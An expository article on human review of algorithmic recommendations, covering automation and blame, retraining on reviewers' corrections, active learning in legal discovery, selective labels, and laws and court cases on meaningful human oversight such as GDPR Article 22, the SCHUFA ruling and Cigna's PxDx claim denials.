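People can also follow recommendations too closely. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) consider a person who expects extra blame for a mistake made against the software's advice. Suppose that refusing a valid insurance claim costs the insurer $100 and paying an invalid one costs $300. The insurer wants the claims handler to refuse a claim if the chance that it is invalid is above

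100 ÷ (100 + 300) = 25%

Suppose the software recommends refusal, and the handler considers the blame for wrongly overruling it as bad as losing another $100. The handler will then refuse any claim with more than a 20% chance of being invalid, because 100 ÷ (100 + 300 + 100) is 20%. Customers whose claims have a 20% to 25% chance of being invalid will be refused money that the insurer would have preferred to pay.

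One remedy in the model is for the software to make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that the handler has no recommendation to go against. McLaughlin and Spiess tested related designs in the online experiment in their 2024 paper, where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The most successful design was based on the assumption that people follow advice mainly when they are uncertain, and it focused on giving them information they lacked. Participants who used it did better than both participants without advice and the best algorithm alone. Participants' jobs and bonuses did not depend on these decisions, so they probably feared blame less than staff in an insurer's office would.

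If the invoice company left a field blank, the clerk would have to code it from scratch. That takes longer, so leaving fields blank would make sense only for invoices that the software often gets wrong and clerks code well by themselves.

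## Corrections and approvals become training data, from the 2010s

The researchers at Alibaba studied workers' overrides and then adjusted the recommended boxes to account for them. Developers of back-office software can do something similar continually by training each new version of the model on people's responses to the last one. This improves the model when people respond correctly, but the model can also learn their mistakes.

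### The retraining loop

The loop has five steps:

1. The system logs the invoice, the recommendation, its confidence score, the clerk's response and the version of the model.
2. The developers decide which responses to use as training labels.
3. They train a new version of the model on the old and new labels together.
4. They test it on cases that they kept out of the training.
5. If it does better than the current version, they release it, and clerks start reviewing its recommendations.

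The model version is easy to leave out of the log, but it helps developers trace errors later. If version 7 turns out to have confused two properties, they can find every approval of a version 7 recommendation for those properties and have someone check them.

Companies act on reviewers' feedback at different speeds. According to *Learning from Accountants*, PredictAP retrains its invoice models every day on its customers' corrections. A Microsoft training module describes a monthly cycle for customer service software, in which developers also turn rejected recommendations into test cases so they will notice if a later version repeats an old mistake.

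Testing on held-back cases can mislead if their labels come from ordinary review. Suppose clerks review all 10,000 invoices in the running example and catch half of the 600 errors. The log then holds 9,700 right codes and 300 wrong ones. A flawless new model would score 97% against this log, while a model that had learned to repeat all 300 mistakes would score 100%, and the developers would prefer it. They can avoid this by testing on the audit sample, which a coder has coded blind.

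### What each response is worth as a label

A rejection is less informative than a correction because it rules out one answer without supplying a better one. Suppose the software gives a bill a 60% chance of belonging under utilities, 30% under repairs and 10% under building improvements, and a clerk rejects utilities without choosing another account. The chances are now 75% for repairs and 25% for improvements, so the developers still have no reliable label.

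Corrections can also be wrong. If clerks fix 300 wrong recommendations but also change 1% of 9,400 correct ones, 94 of the 394 changes in the log, or 24%, are mistakes.

Approvals are plentiful, but each is only modest evidence that the software was right. A recommendation in the running example has a 94% chance of being right before review. If clerks catch half of the errors and never change a right answer, approval raises that chance to 9,400 ÷ 9,700, or 96.9%. For an invoice that the software scored at 60%, approval raises it only to 75%. A matching code from someone who hasn't seen the recommendation is much stronger evidence. Suppose such a coder agrees with 97% of the software's right codes and repeats 5% of its wrong ones. A match then raises the original 94% chance to 99.7%.

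*Learning from Accountants* calls all these responses implicit feedback, because the system collects them from work that clerks do anyway. The order in which a clerk corrects the fields is another example, since it may show that the ledger account depends on the vendor or the property. Explicit feedback comes from questions put to the clerk, which might cover whether an explanation was helpful or which of several explanations helped most. Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty of learning from free text, but it is hard to write options that cover every case.

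After a correction, it could be especially useful to ask whether the new code applies to every bill from this vendor or only to this one. The corrected code alone doesn't show which, so the model can easily generalise too much or too little.

### Learning too fast or too slowly

*Learning from Accountants* points out that a system that learns too quickly may copy a clerk's mistake. One that learns too slowly makes clerks correct the same error repeatedly. If 24% of corrections are mistakes, software that changes a vendor's usual account after a single correction will be wrong about one time in four. Waiting for several matching corrections is safer. Statistics Sweden similarly waited until a description had appeared in three households before adding it to the dictionary. But three corrections take three months for a vendor that bills once a month, compared with a few days for one that sends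 40 bills a month.

Even with daily retraining, corrections may change the model little if developers give each one little weight. Changes in the company's rules can also make old training labels misleading. If the company starts booking a certain repair as an improvement, two years of bills that were coded correctly at the time now teach the model the wrong code. Unless someone relabels or removes them, they will outnumber the clerks' new corrections for a long time.

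### Active learning in lawsuits

Labels cost money, so it helps to choose which cases people label. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, called active learning, in which people label a few cases that the model can't recognise and the model trains on the results. Lawyers have tested active learning on a large scale.

In a lawsuit, one side can demand every document the other holds on some subject. One test request was for everything about fantasy football in a collection of emails from Enron, the failed energy company. Reviewers must find the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands. The main measure of success is recall, the share of relevant documents that the review finds.

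In 2014, Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared three ways to choose the documents that reviewers label:

- In continuous active learning, reviewers judge the documents that the model ranks as most likely to be relevant. The model uses those judgments to rank the rest again, and the process repeats until few relevant documents turn up.
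- In simple active learning, reviewers judge the documents that the model is least sure about. Training then stops, and reviewers read the documents that the finished model ranks highest.
- In passive learning, the model has no say in which documents it learns from. Cormack and Grossman mainly tested random selection.

They simulated eight reviews, using people's judgments from earlier reviews of the same documents. The table shows how many documents reviewers would have had to read to reach 75% recall in four of these simulations.

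| Share of documents that were relevant | Continuous active learning | Simple active learning | Random training documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.36% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| 0.48% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 3.92% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

The last two columns overstate their methods' performance, because they assume the lawyers stopped training at exactly the best moment. On the other hand, Cormack and Grossman developed the continuous method themselves, and their simulated reviewer always gave the same answer for the same document, which real reviewers don't.

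Random selection did badly because relevant documents were so rare. It can also miss whole categories of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of a million emails, 10,000 of them relevant, and 100,000 spreadsheets, 1,000 of them relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, quite possibly none of them relevant, so the model might learn that spreadsheets are never relevant.

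The continuous method needs at least one relevant document to start from. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, showed that one invented from the wording of the request is enough. Their system adds 100 random documents, provisionally labelled irrelevant, trains the model, and gives the reviewer the highest-ranked document. It then replaces the random documents and repeats these steps, each time giving the reviewer a batch about a tenth larger than the last. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, suggest that reviewers can stop once they have rejected 1,000 more documents than they have accepted.

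A company looking for rare duplicate payments has a similar problem and could use the continuous method. Invoice coding is different because every invoice needs a code, so labels on uncertain cases are more useful. A company that sends low-scoring invoices to clerks gets those labels without extra effort, but it gets none for the invoices the software codes wrongly with high confidence.

### Estimating what a review missed

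Lawyers often estimate recall by sampling the documents that nobody reviewed because the model ranked them too low. The sample excludes relevant documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post by Douglas Forrest for ACEDS, an association of specialists in such reviews, shows how much this can matter. Forrest samples all three parts of a hypothetical collection of five million documents.

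| | Reviewers accepted | Reviewers rejected | Nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who sampled only the discard pile would assume that the reviewers had made no mistakes, and would estimate recall as

250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

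With all three samples, the estimate is

225,000 ÷ (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) = 37%

Forrest has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but a real case showed a similar gap. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that one review's recall was 100% when estimated from a sample of the discard pile, but 64% in an expert's blind check of a random sample of all the documents.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data. The first reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. But the expert also rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers had accepted, so part of the gap may reflect different readings of the request. The estimate also rests on only 73 documents that the expert found relevant.

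A federal court in Illinois had already ordered a better test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). It required samples of 500 accepted, 500 rejected and 2,000 unreviewed documents, the same sizes Forrest uses. An expert then judged all 3,000 in one mixed set, without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it. In April 2025, the judge in a case about insulin prices imposed the same method on a defendant that had proposed sampling only the discard pile.

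Mixing the samples matters because people judge documents more strictly when they know they come from the discard pile. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (2024), Harbison, Grossman and colleagues studied barristers reviewing the records of a collapsed Irish insurer. For six categories of document, the researchers could compare a discard-pile test by the original reviewers with a test that also covered reviewers' mistakes. The discard-pile test gave a higher recall in five of the six, including one where it gave 91% against 59%. Harbison and colleagues attribute this to incentives, since every relevant document that reviewers find in the discard pile lowers their own score.

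The invoice company's clerks do not review the 7,000 invoices that score above the referral threshold. Checking a sample of these would reveal some of the 150 errors among them, but none of the 225 errors that clerks approve in the 3,000 referred invoices.

### Learning to defer

Chow's reject option sends a case to a person when the machine's confidence is low, regardless of who that person is. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which a model also learns which cases people handle well. With several reviewers, the basic rule is to give each case to the software or to one of the reviewers, whichever is most likely to be right.

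That rule breaks down when time is short. Suppose Ana and Ben can each review 100 invoices a day, and 200 need review. Their chances of coding an invoice correctly are:

| | 100 ordinary bills | 100 construction bills |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 98% | 90% |
| **Ben** | 95% | 60% |

Ana is better at both kinds of bill, so the basic rule would send her all 200. If Ana takes the ordinary bills and Ben the construction bills, they get 98 + 60 = 158 right. If they swap, they get 90 + 95 = 185 right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that the best fraud analyst should take the cases that the others are most likely to get wrong.

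*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that assigns bank account applications to fraud analysts. One model estimates how likely an application is to be fraudulent, and a second estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. The system then assigns a whole batch at once, to keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible without giving any analyst too much work. Its training data needs only one analyst's decision per case, which is what an office normally has, whereas earlier methods for teams generally assumed that every analyst had judged every case.

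On average, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. In one of the six scenarios, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as refusing an honest customer. If a missed fraud costs 1, the errors on 100 alerts cost 4.6 when the software decided alone, 4.0 when alerts were randomly assigned to the software and analysts, and 3.4 with the new system. In another scenario, the new system did no better than random assignment.

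The nine analysts in the experiment were simulated, as were the 50 in *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023), a public dataset for testing such systems. Simulated analysts make errors according to a formula, which may make their errors easier for a model to predict than a real person's. Real analysts also get tired. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, cites newer work that models fatigue and spreads a limited review budget over time. If nobody reviews an instant-payment alert in time, the payment goes through, and the sender usually can't reverse it.

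Assigning cases this way also distorts reviewers' records. In the example, Ana would be right 90% of the time and Ben 95%, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would think Ben was the better clerk.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Developers training a system to learn who decides well need to know which past decisions were right, and often they can't find out. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* gives the example of a declined card purchase, where nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. Likewise, when a lender refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from lending, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing.

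Doctors have known about the same problem for longer. They usually give a definitive test only to patients they suspect are ill, and in 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed how this distorts estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found that testing a model only on patients with known results can give a badly wrong estimate of its performance on everyone else.

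The distortion can be large. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look identical in a bank's records. A loan officer talks to them, finds that 200 have a signed contract for future work, and lends only to those. Of these, 20 default, or 10%. If the bank had also lent to the other 800, 320 would have defaulted. A model trained on the bank's records will predict a 10% default rate for such applicants. If the bank then uses the model to lend to all 1,000, 34% will default.

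*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the model has estimated risk only for people whom an officer would approve, although the bank wanted an estimate for everyone who applies. Collecting more such records doesn't help, because they don't include the contract that influenced the officer's decision. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that a researcher could correct for the contract if someone had recorded it.

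Without further assumptions, the bank knows only that the default rate for all 1,000 applicants is between 2% (if none of those refused would have defaulted) and 82% (if all would have). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives ranges for cases where the decision-maker had information that isn't in the records. Its single-figure estimates require the assumptions that approval was effectively random among people with the same recorded data, and that everyone had some chance of approval.

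One way to fill the gap is to treat experts' agreement as a label. If officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, developers can train the model as if those applicants would have defaulted. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that combining such labels with observed outcomes worked best in every case except the one where the method was known to fail. But officers who agree may share a prejudice, and training on their decisions would then build that prejudice into the model.

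The bank could also lend to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse, and accept the losses in exchange for the information. A child protection agency can't reasonably run such an experiment by ignoring dangerous reports. Invoice coding is much easier to check, because the document is still there and a competent coder can code it again at any time.

### Approvals that confirm the model's errors

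When clerks review everything in the running example, only 3% of their approvals are wrong, but in training data those 300 approvals confirm half of the model's mistakes.

How much reviewers' mistakes harm a model depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the mistakes are scattered, the model can do better than the people who train it, because it learns what similar cases have in common. In their 2026 analysis, Cormack and Grossman trained a model on 2,000 of the first reviewers' judgments and compared it with the expert. They measured agreement by dividing the number of documents that both sides called relevant by the number that at least one did. Agreement with the expert was 0.36 for the model and 0.32 for the reviewers who had trained it. The difference is small, but learning from the reviewers' mistakes had clearly not made the model less accurate than they were.

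Those reviewers judged the documents by hand. When clerks approve a model's own recommendations, the mistakes they miss are the model's, and a model tends to make the same mistake on similar cases. Suppose it codes all 40 of a year's bills for new boilers as repairs, when the company's rules call them building improvements. What the next version learns depends on how many of the 40 the clerks correct:

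| Catch rate for this mistake | Labels saying "improvements" (right) | Labels saying "repairs" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 33 | 7 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 31% | 12 | 28 |

Beck and colleagues measured the top rate for mistyped or invented numbers and the bottom rate for errors of definition. If the model follows the majority of labels, retraining will fix the mistakes that clerks usually notice and reinforce those they usually miss. At a 31% catch rate, another year of data won't help, because about the same proportion of its labels will be wrong.

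Developers can give corrections more weight than approvals. If reviewers catch 31% of errors, each correction must count for more than 2.2 approvals for the system to learn the right answer. But if each correction counts for three approvals, a single false correction will outweigh two correct approvals for a vendor that has sent only a few bills, and the system will again learn too fast.

A falling override rate wouldn't show that any of this had worked, because a model trained to produce what reviewers accept will be overridden less often even if its answers are no more accurate.

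### Getting better labels

The most direct remedy is to have someone code a random share of the invoices blind. Suppose the company does this each month for 300 of the 3,000 low-scoring invoices and 350 of the 7,000 high-scoring ones. At two minutes each, this takes about 22 hours. The coder should find about 45 errors in the low-scoring sample and seven or eight in the high-scoring one.

The company then has to allow for having sampled one group more heavily. Taken together, the samples suggest an error rate of about 8%, when the true rate is 6%. Statisticians correct this by weighting each case:

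weight = 1 ÷ chance that the case was in the sample

A low-scoring invoice had a 10% chance of being selected, so it counts as 10 invoices, and a high-scoring one had a 5% chance, so it counts as 20. The estimated number of errors is 45 × 10 + 7.5 × 20 = 600, which matches the true number. Cormack and Grossman used the same weighting to estimate recall in their 2014 study. Developers can also use the weights in training, so that the model doesn't overestimate how common difficult invoices are.

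Weighting can't help with cases that had no chance of a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* raises this objection for loans and similar decisions, where experts may refuse some kinds of applicant every time. If the chance is tiny but not zero, the estimate becomes erratic, because one applicant who had a 1 in 1,000 chance of approval would count as 1,000 applicants.

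Blind labels are also scarce. Even at a 10% sampling rate, only about four of the year's 40 boiler bills would get one, too few to outweigh the wrong approvals. They are more useful for discovering the mistake, so that someone can then find the other boiler bills and relabel them. But a small sample can be enough to train a model on a simpler task. In their 2026 analysis, Cormack and Grossman trained a model on 2,000 judgments from a weighted sample of the 45,004 documents that reviewers had originally coded. It roughly matched a commercial generative AI tool on the same documents.

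Some labels can be corrected later, when a vendor complains, a payment bounces, or an accountant finds a wrong entry at the end of the year. If the log links each payment to the original recommendation, the developers can replace the old label. But these events, too, reveal only some errors. A vendor is more likely to complain about an underpayment than an overpayment, and has no reason to care which ledger account the customer used. A model retrained daily may also have learned from a wrong approval for months before the complaint arrives.

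The developers can also consider who gave each label. Suppose Ana catches 80% of the wrong recommendations in known-answer cases and Ben catches 30%. If neither changes correct recommendations, about 1.3% of Ana's approvals are wrong, compared with 4.3% of Ben's, so Ana's approvals should carry more weight in training.

These estimates need regular updating because reviewers change. Harbison and colleagues had pairs of barristers review 10% of each other's documents, which quickly showed when their judgments diverged. In one team of four, a barrister was still marking 87% of documents relevant in the 42nd batch, while a colleague at the same stage had dropped to 3%. The overlapping reviews revealed this drift but didn't stop it or establish who was right. The solicitors who checked some of the overlapping documents disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers did with each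 other.

Alves and colleagues suggest, but did not test, regularly giving each reviewer some randomly chosen cases, so that a skilled analyst who normally gets the hardest ones doesn't look careless. These cases would also provide fresh data for the model that assigns cases to reviewers.

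## Human review as a legal duty, and cases where it was nominal, from 2018

The law may require a human reviewer when software helps to decide whether a person gets a loan, a benefit or an insurance payment. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Choosing a ledger account for a plumber's bill has no such effect on the plumber, so Article 22 does not apply to most invoice coding.

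### How a signature can decide whether Article 22 applies

A company may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. People can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision.

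Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if an employee takes part in the decision, it may not apply, and the applicant may lose the right to demand a human reviewer. An employee who clicks "approve" on every refusal can therefore leave applicants worse off than no employee at all, because the clicks correct no errors but may give the company an argument for denying a proper review later.

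In 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). The UK's regulator likewise said that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because someone has rubber-stamped it. Both warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often.

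How often a reviewer agrees with the software is a poor test of whether they are checking its decisions. If the software is right about 98% of loan applications, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time, and a reviewer who never looks will agree 100% of the time. A lender could tell the two apart much more easily by giving them cases whose correct answers it already knows.

### The SCHUFA judgment

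The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and told it to erase the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

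The EU Court of Justice applied three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, a word the court read broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision had to be based solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring was. Third, it had to affect the person significantly, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU court concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

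The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The judgment closes this gap, so a bank employee's signature at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. Scoring covered by Article 22 is unlawful unless one of the article's three exceptions applies. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law provided one.

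The judgment doesn't specify how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. Following it in "almost all cases" is enough, but a lender that does so in 70% of cases can't be sure whether it meets the test. It is also less clear how the judgment applies when one company both runs the software and employs the reviewer, since that company can explain both the score and the decision. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw wider consequences, comparing credit agencies to AI systems that do preparatory work for people's decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

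### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to assign unemployed people to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software calculated the profile from about two dozen facts and interview answers. The government presented the result as advice that staff could change, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Staff cited lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

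An override rate of 0.58% doesn't by itself prove that nobody was checking. If staff had caught half of the wrong profiles and never changed a right one, the software would have been wrong about 1.2% of the time. A short questionnaire about someone's prospects of finding work is unlikely to be that accurate, so the rate is more likely low because staff missed errors. It also excludes cases where a clerk got a different profile by changing the answers before entering them.

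Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, but for another reason: parliament should have specified in a statute which data the job centres could use. The government abolished the profiles in 2019.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to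 submit 50 denials.

Review was so thin because fully examining small claims cost more than paying them. In the usual process, a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it, and former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 denials and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per denial. A full review of each claim would probably have cost more than that, so the saving depended on doctors doing very little review.

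Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so a denial affected only who paid. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. The documents don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A simple matching rule could be right most of the time, but a doctor who spends a second on a claim can hardly find the rule's errors.

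One of those cases concerned Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed the deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

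Time pressure can also weaken reviews when doctors do open the file. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that Cigna tracked how long its doctors spent on each case. Debby Day, one of the doctors, said her managers warned her to work faster or risk losing her job while she was finding mistakes in files prepared by nurses, such as the wrong patient or body part. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction prevented a near-certain denial but counted against her on speed.

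### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". It also disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side summarises its case, Cigna says that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

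The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case in March 2025 in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had never used the system on their claims. Patients apparently can't always tell which process rejected their claims. The court also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

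The judge let the central complaint proceed. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Courthouse News reports that the judge found it an abuse of discretion to read this as allowing software to decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". At that stage a judge assumes the patients' account is true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

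That question is still open. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* in which both sides asked for more time. They proposed March 2027 as the deadline for arguments over whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

*UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) describes a similar suit over elderly patients' care. The complaint alleges that the software has a 90% error rate, because patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. But it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients probably have unusually strong cases, so the 90% is a poor estimate of how often the software is wrong. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025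 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue.

### New American rules for health insurers

The patients suing Cigna rely on an older California law requiring a licensed professional to make decisions about medical necessity. A newer California law, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Software that assists with these decisions must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups of patients.

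In April 2025 the insurance broker NFP noted that several other states were considering rules on insurers' use of AI. Texas has since barred insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make adverse decisions, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The federal government stated in 2024 that insurers offering private Medicare plans for older people may use software to assist with coverage decisions but must base those decisions on the individual patient.

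Arizona's wording most directly addresses the practice alleged at Cigna, because it regulates how the doctor decides as well as who signs. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills directly, and these plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work. For those patients, the federal suit against Cigna may matter more than the state laws.

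### What the rules require of a reviewer

Britain wrote meaningful review into statute with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* sets out that a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The act also made it easier to use automated decisions. Companies can generally make them if they inform people, hear their side and offer human intervention, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Under the old law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, had advised that reviewers need the competence and authority to override the software and should weigh all the relevant information.

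California's privacy agency set a more precise test for human involvement in its rules on automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing and jobs. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by January 2027.

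Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or entitlement to public benefits. Organisations that use high-risk systems have separate duties.

| | UK act and earlier ICO guidance | California privacy rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | Able to assess and override the result | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Competence and training |
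| **Information** | All relevant information | The output and other relevant information | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output |
| **Time** | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum, but "necessary support" |
| **Authority** | Can change the result | Can make or change the decision | Can disregard, override or stop the system |

The Polish clerks had the authority to change a profile, and Cigna's doctors had both authority and medical training, but both groups seem to have lacked time, which is where these rules are weakest. A regulator could still argue that nobody can analyse a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but it would be much harder to argue the same about 45 seconds.

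Article 14 also requires developers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this addresses awareness more than causes such as the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. The flight-simulator experiments partly support this objection, because teaching students about the bias reduced only one of its two kinds of error.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

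### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues that requirements like these can do harm as well as fail to help. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise a person's discretion to depart from the software's decision, and 7 require meaningful involvement. A token reviewer can satisfy the first kind. The second relies on people knowing when to override the software, but their overrides often make decisions worse. The third doesn't define "meaningful", and the usual ways of making involvement meaningful, such as explanations and freedom to disagree, haven't reliably improved decisions.

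Agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green thinks judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

The reassurance of human review causes harm because it lets officials defend a poor system by pointing to the person who checks it, then blame that person when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief said the technology hadn't failed and blamed a bad investigation, despite admitting that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the officials who chose the system and the companies that sold it are more responsible than the detective.

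Courts can also be reassured by human oversight. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult software that predicts reoffending if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the software's risk score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that can't change any is useless.

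Green's alternative would require an agency to justify the software in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the use is acceptable at all, that the software is accurate and fair enough, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgment. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also have to test how people use the software, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the software.

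Green's most persuasive point is the demand for evidence. None of the policies in the survey required agencies to test people and software together before use, though using cases with known answers makes such testing fairly easy. Green's general verdict on human reviewers is too pessimistic, as the American child protection trial suggests. Public approval doesn't guarantee a good system, since a council can vote for a bad one. Green thinks software should do most or all of the work where it is trustworthy and little discretion is needed. Routine invoice coding would often meet both conditions.

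### Someone who can hear the case

Defenders of human review reply that it has a purpose beyond reducing errors. Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgment, because no set of rules anticipates every circumstance. Danielle Citron warned in 2008 that automated decisions threaten due process when people receive no notice and can't inspect or challenge the reasons. On this view, applicants are owed a person who will listen, explain the decision and change it if it is wrong, even if software makes fewer mistakes overall.

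This defence fits a review that the person requests better than one done out of sight. A clerk who approves a refusal usually has the same data as the software, but an applicant who appeals can add something new, like the signed contracts in the earlier loan example. The outside doctor who overturned van Terheyden's denial had read the medical record. Under California's privacy rules, a business need not let people opt out of some automated decisions if it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result.

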